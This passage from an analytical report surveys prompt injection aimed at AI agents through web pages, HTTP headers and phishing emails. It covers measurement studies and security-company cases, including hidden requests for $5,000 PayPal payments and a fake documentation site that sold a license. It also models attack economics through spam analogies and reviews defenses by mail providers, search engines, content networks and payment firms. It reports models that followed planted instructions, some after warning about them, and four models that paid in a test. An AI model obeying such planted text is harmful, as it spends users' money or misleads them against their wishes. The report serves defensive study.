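| Large | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 13.8% |
| Closed | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 25.1% |

The closed models, whose developers don't publish their size, were GPT-5.4 and a small model from ByteDance. They followed injections in only five runs, too few for a precise rate. Some of the other rates are low because runs failed, not because the models resisted the injections. When models received the server's full response, including headers, about 26% of runs ended in an error, mostly because the text was too long. In six runs, a model warned about an injection and followed it anyway.

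These rates are far below what adaptive attackers achieve in the laboratory. Most writers of these injections published one sentence and left it unchanged. The models also had no tools and only had to write a summary, so the experiment can't show how often an agent with access to email or payments would act on such text.

*Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) tested the agents that happened to visit Martin Monperrus's personal website. For 11 days in April 2026, its pages contained one of three hidden instructions to contact a particular address and give the agent's name. The server logged 48 requests to that address, not counting the site's own tests. A request without a name only partly confirms that an agent followed the instruction, because an ordinary crawler might try any address it finds. Unlike a search of saved pages, this method can detect agents in real use following hidden instructions.

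### Google's repeated scans

Google published a similar study in April 2026. The company searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, for well-known prompt injection phrases. It then used Gemini to classify the intent of each passage and assess whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. A large share of the initial matches were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

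Most of the injections were pranks, helpful guidance, promotion or deterrence. One page had instructions for AI readers to change their tone, and another had instructions to add context to their summaries, which Google considers harmless. A more aggressive site owner tried to send agents to a page that never finishes loading.

Google found only a few attempts at data theft, and its published example was a site owner's experiment. It also found several commands to delete a user's files, but thought the one it published was unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced attacks that security researchers had published in 2025.

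Google found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. This is the best available measurement of growth, because Google repeated the same search on different editions of the archive. But it didn't publish the underlying numbers, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If the numbers are small, one site that copies a sentence onto many pages could account for the whole rise. Three months is also too short to establish a trend for later years.

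### Messages to agents in HTTP headers

*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, October 2026) reports a search of 217 million server responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September edition. Andrews looked for any header written for an AI system, hostile or not. She works for Signals Corps, a company that sells security for AI agents.

She found such headers on 7,959 sites. Of these, 7,271 pointed agents to another resource, usually a file that describes the site for AI readers. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. Signals Corps also read the description files of 113,457 sites and found two injection attempts. Many site owners now write to agents, and the great majority are trying to help.

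Andrews also tested three Claude models in Anthropic's coding agent. By default, they detected her test headers but did not act on them. When the user's request told them to follow the site's directions, they did so in seven of nine runs. The user had given the site that authority, so this failure differs from mistaking a page for the user. It could still be common, since people often ask an agent to follow the instructions on a page.

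### Cases from security companies

Security companies have published individual cases, many of them from data they collect in their own work. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, described 12 cases in March 2026. Several were attempts to take money. One page had instructions for the agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, and others had instructions to donate, buy a subscription or buy running shoes. Other pages were meant to get recommendations for a fake betting site and good reviews for a spa.

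In an earlier case, from December 2025, a scam page advertising "military glasses" contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve the ad. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this kind of attack working on a review system in real use.

Across Unit 42's data, the most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 doesn't give the number of cases behind these percentages. It rates severity by intent, so it classes a command to delete a database as critical even if no agent would obey it.

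Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written for the security company Forcepoint in April 2026, described ten live pages. Two sought payments, one with the same $5,000 PayPal request that Unit 42 had found. The others included a page from a consultant who wanted AI summaries to mention his services and a page that asked for a poem about corn.

Sewani classes another page as an attempt to steal an API key, a password that one program uses to access another. But the page also contains an instruction to the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking exercise, so it may have been part of one.

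Sewani takes the shared wording on different sites as a sign of organized tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more shared wording but no evidence of coordination. Shared wording could also come from people copying well-known jokes. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint reports and noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

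*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, has stronger evidence of organization. Zscaler examined a site that posed as documentation for a programming tool, used search keywords to attract agents, and told them to buy a $3 license to fix an error. The company traced the site to a GitHub account with ten projects, each linking to a similar website. One of those websites was the running-shoe site that Unit 42 had listed four months earlier as a separate case.

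Zscaler gave a test agent a payment tool with no spending limit and no real money, then ran it on the site with 26 models. Four of them paid: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler also tested a fake version of DeBank, a cryptocurrency service, that presented itself to AI models as the official site. No model accepted the fake when given the real site for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

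These tests don't show that anyone lost money. The cryptocurrency account named on the documentation site had received payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the amount requested on the site. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, still describes the campaigns as "resulting in financial losses". Researchers who count incidents from such databases could therefore record a laboratory test as a theft.

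All of these companies sell protection against such attacks. They publish the pages' addresses, so others can check that the pages exist. Their commercial interest is more likely to affect which cases they choose and how they describe them. Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "actively weaponizing" the technique, while Google, which examined far more pages, saw mainly experiments and pranks. Google has an interest too, since it develops agents and wants people to trust them.

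### Phishing emails written for AI assistants

Criminals have also begun to write for the AI assistants that read people's email. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October that the email security company Barracuda had found phishing messages with hidden instructions, meant to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's assistant. Five days later Arntz (2026), writing for the security company Malwarebytes, warned of the same kind of message in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*.

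A criminal who sends this kind of phishing message is emailing people anyway, so adding a few sentences for AI assistants takes almost no extra work and is worthwhile even if very few assistants obey them. By contrast, a website aimed at agents has to attract its own visitors.

Email campaigns can also be far larger than anything in the web studies. In July, Underhill (2026) reported in *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* that Barracuda had found more than a million phishing emails with extra text meant to mislead AI filters. The emails used an old spam trick and targeted filters rather than agents, but the campaign shows how quickly a criminal with a mailing list could distribute hijacking content. A campaign of that size would contain about 65 times as many messages as the number of injections Khodayari and colleagues found.

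### What the searches miss

The web studies undercount content aimed at agents, and they miss some kinds more than others. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of injections try to replace the model's current task, but most of their search phrases were commands of that kind, so the figure partly reflects how they searched. They may also have missed heavily disguised text and text in languages other than English, and they treat their total as a lower bound.

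Keyword searches are worst at finding persuasion that contains no command. Promotional content could therefore be much more common than the 1,521 injections in the table suggest, and nobody has a good estimate.

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that some companies were putting promotional instructions behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, rather than in the page text. Clicking the button opened the visitor's own AI assistant with a prewritten request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. That second instruction could affect later conversations unrelated to the page. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all ordinary businesses.

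Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. Google has seen injections on social media but left them for a separate study. The crawl is also missing private documents, calendar invitations and messages, which a personal agent may read more than the public web. The finding that user posts account for only 1.4% of injections may not hold for sites where users write nearly everything.

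Cloaking would hide content from these searches too. If a site showed its hostile version only to one company's agent, Common Crawl would save the harmless version. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the visitor was an AI bot, and 136 of them had classed Common Crawl's crawler as one. These sites already distinguish machines from people, so they could serve each group different content.

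Searches also overcount, because people who write about attacks quote them. Unit 42's article opens with a note telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. This note is itself an instruction to agents on a public page, though it is meant to protect them. According to Andrews, a detector that relied only on header names would have wrongly flagged 910 sites.

### Implications for the three views

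The low numbers seem at first to favor containment. Khodayari and colleagues found so few injections that an agent reading 100 random pages of the public web a day would encounter one about every three and a half years. At most ten of the 1.2 billion pages contained attempts at data theft, so a million such agents would together encounter at most about one a day.

The low number of attempts shows that most people aren't trying hard to hijack agents, but it is little evidence of how well defenses would hold if they did. Filters could easily block 54 templates, though the people who wrote them have had little reason to disguise them. Spammers began misspelling words only after filters had learned to block the correct spellings.

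Evidence about who writes this content also supports the settlement view. Most injections come from site owners, and many concern copying, training and automated visits. These owners want something AI companies could offer, such as payment or a reliable way to refuse. Khodayari and colleagues call for machine-readable access rules that companies can enforce. Other owners already seem to welcome agents, since many headers guide agents to useful files.

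The view that hostile content will escalate rests on the trend. Google's count of malicious cases rose by a third in three months, at least one operator has built a group of websites to take payments from agents, and phishers now address AI assistants. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks.

Hostile pages are so rare that their number could grow for years before they became common. A hundredfold increase would still put injections on fewer than one page in a thousand. But agents don't choose pages at random. The operator of the fake documentation site used search keywords to reach agents looking for a particular tool, and phishers send hostile text straight to users' inboxes. An agent's risk therefore depends much more on its search results and its user's email than on the share of web pages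 that are hostile.

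## Whether attacks on agents pay

A criminal can profit from an attack that nearly always fails, as long as each attempt is cheap enough. The break-even rate is the lowest share of attempts that must succeed for an attack to cover its cost. An attacker spends the number of attempts times the cost of each one, and earns the number of attempts times the success rate times the profit from each success. Setting the two amounts equal cancels out the number of attempts:

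break-even rate = cost per attempt ÷ profit per success

Spam needs far fewer buyers than postal advertising to break even. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) puts the cost of a mailed advertisement at between 25 cents and $1. If each sale earns a profit of $50, one letter in every 50 to 200 has to produce a sale to cover that cost. Rao and Reiley's table of advertising costs puts spam at about $33 per million messages. At the same profit per sale, spam breaks even at 0.66 sales per million messages, or one sale per 1.5 million messages or so.

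### Inside the Storm botnet

Only spammers normally know how often spam leads to a sale. Kanich and colleagues found out by taking over a small part of Storm, a large botnet. The criminals' master servers issued orders, some infected computers (the proxies) relayed them, and others (the workers) sent the spam. Storm turned any infected computer that accepted outside connections into a proxy, so the researchers infected machines of their own under controlled conditions and ran eight proxies.

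As instructions passed through these proxies, the researchers' software changed the links in the spam to point to harmless copies of the advertised sites. One was an online pharmacy that mostly sold "male-enhancement" drugs. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but the checkout button led to an error page, and the researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale. Two other campaigns, "Postcard" and "April Fool", offered a program for viewing an electronic postcard. The criminals' program infected the computer with Storm, so the researchers replaced it with one that only reported that someone had run it.

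| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages assigned | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Sales or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Messages per success | 12.4 million | 265,000 | 178,000 |

By Rao and Reiley's figures, the pharmacy campaign needed about 230 sales to break even. It made 28 in 26 days, worth $2,731.88 in total. Online pharmacies paid their advertisers a commission of 40% to 50%, so a hired spammer would have earned at most about $1,370. Sending the campaign's messages at the retail price of just under $80 per million would have cost more than $25,000. The campaign would have been profitable only if sending cost less than about $4 per million.

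The Storm botnet kept sending pharmacy spam, which suggests that it was profitable. Kanich and colleagues think the botnet's owners ran the campaign themselves and so paid no one to send it. Their main cost would have been the labor of perhaps two or three good programmers. The researchers' eight proxies handled roughly 1.5% of Storm's workers, and scaling up gives sales of about $7,000 a day for the whole botnet. The researchers warn that 28 sales are a small sample and that the rates they measured shouldn't be applied to other kinds of campaign.

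The postcard campaigns succeeded about 50 to 70 times as often as the pharmacy campaign, but each success was worth much less. Around 2011, criminals could buy access to infected computers in Western countries for about 20 cents each. At that price, a million postcard messages would have yielded roughly $1 worth of infected machines, compared with about $4 in commission from a million pharmacy messages. Success rates for attacks on agents also need to be adjusted for what each success earns, because an attacker earns nothing when an agent obeys a request for a poem.

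### Cutting off the money

Spammers also had to collect payment, and in 2011 several of the same researchers looked for weak points in that process. They attempted 120 purchases from sites advertised in spam, using a different prepaid Visa card for each. Of these, 76 were authorized and 56 settled. The researchers used the card records to identify the sellers' banks and found only 13. Three of those banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by spam volume. A spammer could replace a blocked domain for about a dollar, but a seller needed days or weeks to open a new merchant account, which is required to accept card payments.

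McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, studied what happened when card networks put pressure on those banks. Over two years, the researchers attempted 676 orders from 25 groups selling drugs and 15 selling counterfeit software, and completed 429. From November 2011, owners of the counterfeited brands also made test purchases and complained to the card networks about the accounts that took the money. The networks traced each account to its bank, which risked fines if it did nothing. All but a handful of the accounts disappeared within 30 days.

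Accounts also sometimes stopped working without a complaint, so McCoy and colleagues compared those cases with the ones that followed a complaint. The table shows what happened to a seller's later orders after an account stopped working.

| Outcome | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller used the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
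| Seller used another bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| No later order succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

Complaints drove most drug sellers to another bank, but few of them out of business. Software sellers were more likely to stop, although the table covers only 16 of their accounts that drew complaints. One software group told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank. A forum user wrote that the software trade was nearly over, and a week later that every such group had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to a software manufacturer that pursued all the sellers and complained about each new account they opened.

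Even sellers who found another bank lost money when they switched. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller who lost an account could forfeit more than $1 million.

Just as spammers had adapted to filters, some drug sellers began phoning new customers or asking for photo identification to keep out investigators. These checks also put off real buyers, and one advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders were completed. If nine in ten buyers give up, the expected profit per order falls from $50 to $5, and the break-even rate for spam rises from one order in 1.5 million messages to one in 150,000.

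Other sellers disguised drug sales as groceries or cosmetics in the card records. McCoy (2016) later described payment processors that screened out test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators. According to Nilson Report's *How Criminal Merchants Launder Card Payments*, the card networks' problem with fraudulent merchants has worsened in recent years. Pressure on payments can make an attack unprofitable, but only while that pressure continues.

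### How many agents a hostile page needs

A web page costs the same to build however many agents visit it, so its owner needs enough visits to recover that cost:

visits needed = cost of the page ÷ (profit per success × success rate)

Suppose, for illustration, that a hostile page costs $50 to build and promote and that each success earns $50, so one success covers the cost. In the trials by Khodayari and colleagues, closed models followed planted instructions in 0.6% of runs and small models in 4.2%. At those rates, the attacker would break even, on average, after about 167 visits by agents using closed models or about 24 by agents using small models.

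These numbers greatly overstate how easy theft is. The models in the trials were summarizing pages and had no money to send, and following an instruction could mean just switching to German.

Suppose that one visiting agent in 100 can pay without its user's approval, that one in 100 of those obeys the page, and that one payment in 10 goes through and isn't reversed. That gives one successful theft per 100,000 visits, so the attacker would need 100,000 visits to recover the $50 spent on the page. The table compares the three success rates for three amounts of profit.

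| Profit per success | Visits needed at 4.2% | At 0.6% | At one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 397 | 2,778 | 1.7 million |
| $50 | 24 | 167 | 100,000 |
| $5,000 | 1 | 2 | 1,000 |

Attackers have requested both the smallest and the largest of these amounts on real pages. The fake documentation site that Zscaler investigated charged $3 for a license, and Rescana, a security company, describes a version with a price of 0.0012 ether, a small amount of cryptocurrency. On other pages, attackers requested $5,000 through PayPal. The larger request earns more in the table, which assumes that agents obey both equally often. A $3 payment is more likely to fall below a spending limit and escape the user's notice, but asking for $5,000 still earns more on average unless it succeeds less than 1/1,667 as often.

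The weakest assumption is that only one agent in 100 can pay without approval. If half of them could, thefts would rise to one per 2,000 visits, and the $50 page would break even after 2,000 visits. Developers would have to make their models 50 times less likely to obey the page to offset that. The assumed rate of obedience may also be too low for some models, since four of the 26 in Zscaler's payment test paid.

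Attracting 100,000 agents to an unknown website is hard, but an attacker can reach them by email instead. At Rao and Reiley's price, a million messages cost $33, though filters stop most of them and many recipients have no assistant that reads their mail. A phisher who already makes money from human victims has covered that cost and only has to add a few sentences aimed at the assistant, so the break-even success rate for those sentences is close to zero. The first widespread attacks on agents are therefore more likely to come through phishing than through web pages.

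Attacks on chosen victims differ from mass theft because one success can be worth a great deal. An attacker who spends $5,000 per attempt on companies whose confidential files would sell for $100,000 breaks even if 5% of attempts succeed. Chen and colleagues' adaptive attackers exceeded that rate against every agent they tested, even on tasks that required an action. They had more feedback than most criminals would, and the $100,000 is an invented figure. But a defense that makes mass theft unprofitable may still leave a few companies worth attacking.

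### When the agent only has to recommend

Promotional content doesn't need the agent to pay anyone. Its author earns money when the user buys the product or visits the site, and that author is often a lawful business. The text costs almost nothing to add to a page that already exists, so the main cost is the risk of a penalty:

extra profit > chance of being caught × loss if caught

A hypothetical hotel's website receives 2,000 agent visits a month. Agents recommend the hotel in 10% of those visits, and a hidden sentence raises that to 12%, which adds 40 recommendations. If one in five leads to a booking and each booking earns $40, the sentence is worth $320 a month. If a search engine that found the sentence would remove the hotel from its results, costing the hotel $20,000, the sentence pays only when the monthly chance of being caught is below 1.6%.

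A reputable hotel might decide against adding hidden praise. A fraudster with a disposable domain risks almost nothing by adding it, and a hotel that makes the same claim in visible text also risks almost nothing, because that breaks no rule. If rivals use hidden praise to take bookings from the reputable hotel, it has a reason to copy them, even though the gains largely cancel out once every hotel does the same.

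This kind of manipulation is also easier than theft, since Chen and colleagues' attackers changed agents' answers more often than they got the agents to act. But those attackers kept revising their text until it worked, and most businesses would write a sentence once and leave it. The tests also measured changed answers, not purchases, and a user who reads the recommendation may still choose another hotel.

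Comparing sources appears to help agents resist deception. In Zscaler's DeBank test, models accepted the fake site only when they didn't have the real one for comparison. A seller should therefore gain more from promotional text when an agent has little else to read, as with a new or obscure product. One page can't outweigh the many independent reviews of a famous brand.

Some injections on the web are aimed at search rankings rather than sales. Khodayari and colleagues found 346 injections, on ten sites, that tried to get links to a website into a model's output. Links have had commercial value since search engines began using them to rank pages, so an author could profit from these injections even if no user bought anything. The study didn't measure effects on sales or rankings, so its count of promotional injections shows only that some site owners think the text is worth adding.

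The most worrying case combines promotion with fraud. The fake shops described by National Trading Standards receive hundreds of visitors a day from AI recommendations. Because the visitors make the payments themselves, the fraudster doesn't need an agent that can spend money or a way past its approval screen. If 1% of 300 daily visitors paid $50 each, a shop would take in $150 a day. The 1% and the $50 payment are invented, but even a tenth of that income would recover the cost of a $50 page within four days.

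Such a shop has the same weakness as the drug and software sellers, because it has to accept payments in a form that ordinary customers use. It would suffer if agents chose more carefully what to recommend or if payment firms acted against its accounts, but spending limits on agents wouldn't affect it.

### The trade in attack tools

Criminals have begun to sell tools for hijacking agents. Proofpoint, an email security company, found sellers advertising them on underground forums in 2026 and described the methods as still experimental. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the tools hide instructions in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations. Prices start at about $150 a month, according to *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026).

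At $50 per theft, a subscriber would need three thefts a month to cover the fee. If one visit in 100,000 led to a theft, that would take 300,000 agent visits a month. A subscriber who stole valuable data, or whose main business was phishing people, could recover the fee with a single success.

A tool's asking price doesn't show that buyers make money with it, because the seller collects the fee whether or not the attacks work and can profit from curious beginners for some time. Older criminal AI products raise similar doubts. Rapid7, a security company, notes that there has been limited independent checking of what GhostGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, can do. More convincing evidence would be customers who keep renewing, sellers who take a share of the proceeds instead of a fee, or prices that rise with demand.

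Criminal interest in AI is growing from a low base. Researchers at the security company Sophos have seen more forum posts since January 2026 from people who want to hire or work with AI specialists, including prompt engineers, but they found that only a limited number of criminals currently use generative AI. This limited use is consistent with the small number of theft attempts found on the web.

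The small number of attempts could mean that theft from agents doesn't pay, or that few criminals have tried it yet. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because their estimates of an attacker's costs can be wrong by a factor of 20. The Storm botnet's pharmacy spam campaign looked certain to lose money at market prices, but its owners kept running it, probably because their own costs were far lower.

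### Missing evidence of profit

Google, Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler published cases of attempted attacks on AI agents in 2026, but the cases don't show how much money the attackers made. The cryptocurrency account named on the site that Zscaler investigated showed no payment matching the site's price.

Losses could also go unrecorded. A user who finds an unexpected $3 charge may take it for a subscription or ignore it. A bank that investigates sees a payment made from the customer's account with the customer's credentials, and may have no record of the page the agent had just read. Data theft leaves even less trace until someone uses the data.

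Estimating the profit from attacks on agents would take three numbers that public studies haven't yet supplied together: how many agents with spending powers visit hostile pages, how often they pay, and how much of the money the attacker keeps. Researchers could measure the first two much as Kanich and colleagues measured spam, by building a harmless copy of a hostile page with a checkout that records payment attempts but takes no money. Martin Monperrus counted agents that followed hidden instructions to contact an address, which shows that the first step is feasible on an ordinary personal website. The third number would have to come from payment firms, which can see the accounts that receive the money.

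For now, the case that mass theft from agents would be profitable rests on calculations with invented inputs, though they do show which inputs matter most. Using web pages to steal from agents looks unprofitable while few agents can pay without approval. It could quickly become profitable if many could, even if the attacks didn't improve. Fake shops and phishing emails don't depend on that change, because they already make money from human victims.

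## What browsers, search engines, networks and payment firms can do

Most people who write hostile content have to go through intermediaries, such as mail providers and payment firms, to reach an agent or collect money from its user. Mail providers can see a phishing campaign before any assistant reads it, and payment firms can see which accounts receive stolen money.

Intermediaries decided much of the outcome in both spam and ad blocking because they controlled access to audiences or their money, and spammers and publishers couldn't easily go around them. Mail providers saw the same spam arriving in millions of accounts, refused connections from machines on blocklists and set terms for bulk senders. A few banks determined whether spammers' shops could accept card payments. In ad blocking, Eyeo took payment to let ads through its blocker, and Google weakened rival blockers by changing Chrome's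 rules for extensions.

With agents, more firms share the power to block content. Agent developers serve users, while content networks serve the sites that agents visit, and each firm mostly blocks what bothers its own customers.

| Intermediary | What it sees | What it can block | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent developer | Everything the model reads and does | Planted text and risky tool calls | Users who trust the agent |
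| Mail provider | Messages to many accounts | Messages, before an assistant reads them | Customers for its mail service |
| Browser | The page as a person would see it | Hidden text, scripts and extensions | Influence over which agent people use |
| Search engine | Copies of most public pages | A page's place in the results | Better results, with ads beside them |
| Content network | Visits to a large number of sites | Visitors | Fees from sites and AI companies |
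| Payment firm | The payer, the seller and the amount | Payments and sellers' accounts | Fees and fewer disputes |

### Filtering before the model reads

Google runs both a mail service and an assistant that reads the mail. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how the company protects Gemini, its AI model, in Gmail, Docs and its other office products. Google looks for new attacks by having testers and automated programs attack the products, rewarding outside researchers who report weaknesses, and following public reports. Staff reproduce each new attack, check that it isn't a duplicate and add it to a catalog. A program then generates variants, some for training the defenses and others for testing them.

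The defenses Google can change fastest are fixed rules in a central policy engine, which staff can edit without retraining a model. Some rules require the user's confirmation, some clean up links, and others limit which tools an agent may use in sequence. For example, a rule could stop an agent from sending email just after it has read a stranger's document. Google also retrains the programs that detect attacks and trains Gemini to ignore planted commands. It measures the effect of a new defense by running simulated attacks with the defense on and then off.

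Mail providers developed much the same routine against spam. Gavish doesn't expect the routine to end, since prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on." Gavish reports that training Gemini has reduced the success rate of attacks, but doesn't give the rate. Google increased its generation of synthetic attack data by 75%, but that figure doesn't measure protection. Experiments with automated attackers by He and colleagues suggest that thousands of variants of a few tricks may add little.

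A browser could pass the model only the words it displays, which would remove hidden text for every agent that used the browser.

### Search engines and AI answers

A search engine can keep a hostile page from being found. Google clarified on May 15, 2026 that its spam policy covers attempts to manipulate the AI-generated responses in its search results. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), the update applied existing rules to AI answers and added no new ones. Google looks for violations with automated systems and sometimes human reviewers, and it can rank an offending site lower or remove it from the results.

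The policy forbids white text on a white background, which Saxton used on his test page, and text with a font size of zero, when their only purpose is to manipulate search engines. It allows menus that open when a visitor clicks them, and text that only screen readers can access if it is meant to help their users. Some agents read pages through the same accessibility information that screen readers use, so a reviewer has to judge whether a hidden sentence is meant for blind visitors or for an agent.

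Google's definition of cloaking may also miss some attacks on agents, because it covers only differences between what people and search engines see. A site could show both of them a harmless page and show a hostile one only to agents. A low ranking in Google also does not protect an agent that reaches the site through a link in an email.

Demotion is also a clumsy remedy for planted comments. If a stranger hides an instruction in a review on a hotel's site, removing the site from search results punishes the hotel. Search engines are therefore best placed to act against promotional content written by a site's operator, because the operator would lose traffic.

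### How an agent proves its identity

Content networks, the servers that stand between websites and their visitors, deal with the other side of the contest, the agents that arrive at a site. Cloudflare, one of the largest, handles more than 20% of the web, and nearly 80% of leading AI companies are also its customers, according to its July 2026 review, *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear).

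Sites have a growing reason to tell harmless automated visitors from malicious ones. Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms rose 7,851% in a year, according to HUMAN Security, a bot-detection company, in Fortune (2026). PPC Land's *AI agents are now buying things and fraud looks identical* reports that HUMAN also found almost equal rates of harmless and malicious automation in 2025, differing by half of one percent. A site that blocked all automated visitors would therefore turn away roughly one harmless visit for each malicious one.

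Browsers and crawlers already send a user-agent string, a line of text that gives their name, but any program can write any name there. Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, uses cryptographic signatures instead. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* documentation and an explainer by Noqta, a technology vendor, describe how it works:

1. The agent's operator creates a secret key for signing and a matching public key for checking signatures, then publishes the public key in a directory on its own website.
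2. Whenever the agent requests a page, its software uses the secret key to sign the name of the site it is visiting and the address of the directory.
3. The request carries three extra headers. One gives the directory's address, another lists what the software signed and when the signature expires, and the third contains the signature.
4. The site, or its content network, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
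5. The site then applies its own rules to the identified visitor. Akamai, another large content network, lets its customers admit, challenge, delay or block it.

A copied signature won't work at another site, because it covers the original site's name, and it won't work anywhere after it expires.

Cloudflare created a separate category for "signed agents" in August 2025. Lee's *The age of agents* describes these as agents that individual users direct, unlike a crawler that collects pages for one company. Operators apply through a form and must follow Cloudflare's policy. The first signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

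Other companies have since adopted the protocol. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* names Vercel, Shopify and Visa among those that had implemented it by October 2025. Shopify announced in May 2026 that it signs its bots and agents, and Google began signing requests from its bots and crawlers in June, according to CHEQ, a security vendor. Crawlbase (2026), which sells web-crawling tools, notes that in August the protocol was still an individual's draft that no standards group had adopted, although content networks were already enforcing it. A list of large adopters doesn't show what share of agent visits carry a signature.

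#### Why an agent might not sign

An agent that signs its requests is easier to admit and also easier to block. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unsigned agent passes for a person on 70% of sites, while a signed agent gets into exactly the sites that accept agents. Signing then increases access only if more than 70% of sites accept agents. If only half do, an agent that signs can use fewer sites than one that poses as a person.

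Default settings therefore affect developers' incentive to identify their agents honestly. From September 15, 2026, new Cloudflare sites block AI agents and training crawlers on pages with advertising unless the owner chooses otherwise, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline* (2026). The change gives publishers bargaining power, but it also gives developers a reason to disguise their agents as human visitors.

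A valid signature shows who sent an agent, but not what the agent will do. *Web Bot Auth* (2026), from the bot-protection vendor Prosopo, notes that a well-identified agent may still do something a site doesn't want. Signing also creates a risk for the agent, because a hostile site that can verify it is dealing with ChatGPT agent can serve that agent a page written for its known weaknesses and show everyone else a harmless one. Web Bot Auth makes this kind of cloaking more reliable, so developers who sign their agents' requests should also check suspicious sites with unsigned visits.

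### Charging agents and trapping them

Once a network can identify visitors, it can charge them. Cloudflare began testing pay per crawl in July 2025. According to Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl*, a site owner sets one price per request for the whole site, then chooses whether each crawler gets in free, pays or is blocked. A crawler that must pay receives the page if its request says it accepts the price. Otherwise it receives the price and the code 402, "Payment Required," and can try again. Cloudflare collects the money as the merchant of record, the firm that formally makes the sale.

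Owners who don't want to set a price can still open a negotiation. Cloudflare's *The next step for content creators in working with AI bots* describes a setting that sends a blocked crawler the 402 code with a message, such as an address for buying a license.

Charging per request can earn publishers more from agents than from training crawlers. If an article costs 1 cent per request and an AI company fetches it once to use in 1,000 answers, the publisher earns 1 cent. If an agent fetches it separately for each of 1,000 users, the publisher earns $10. TechCentral.ie (2026) reported in July that Cloudflare was changing its model to pay publishers by how often AI companies use their work. Cloudflare also announced a tool that month for charging selected visitors, human or automated, for pages and data, according to *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*.

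A market for content exists, though mostly outside this system. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but acknowledge that most are individually negotiated and unlikely to replace all the income publishers have lost. They give no figures for how many sites use pay per crawl or what those sites earn from it, so there is better evidence that large publishers can reach agreements than that small ones can.

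Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) introduced an optional tool against crawlers that ignore a site's rules, available to all customers, including those on free plans. When the network detects a misbehaving bot, it adds links that human visitors can't see, with a tag that tells crawlers not to follow them. Only crawlers that ignore the tag reach the series of AI-generated pages behind the links, which wastes their time and computing power. Cloudflare also records these crawlers' details and uses them to protect every customer who blocks AI bots, much as a blocklist identifies a spamming machine to everyone who uses the list.

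Cloudflare chose this method because attackers who are blocked know to try something else. The Decoder's *Cloudflare unveils AI maze to trap unwanted web crawlers* quotes the company's concern about "a never-ending arms race." The labyrinth delays that response but can't prevent it, because a crawler's developer can learn to recognize the links. An agent that reads only visible text would never encounter them, but one that also reads hidden text might follow them and keep its user waiting while it reads generated pages unrelated to the task.

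AI Labyrinth and a hijacker's page both hide content from people and leave it for machines to find. A developer that teaches its agent to distrust all hidden links therefore also weakens the labyrinth, and content networks have no reason to help developers do this.

### Proof that the user agreed to pay

When an agent makes a purchase, the payment firm knows the card, the seller and the amount, but not what the user requested. A purchase by a hijacked agent can therefore look identical to one the user asked for. Several payment and technology companies have designed protocols that add a record of the user's request.

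Google published one of these, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. It relies on mandates, which are digital records signed with a cryptographic key so that any alteration can be detected. In the first version, a user who is present approves the seller, items and price in the final basket by signing a "cart mandate". A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs an "intent mandate" in advance, with conditions such as a product, a price limit and an expiry date. A third record goes to the card network and the bank to show that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

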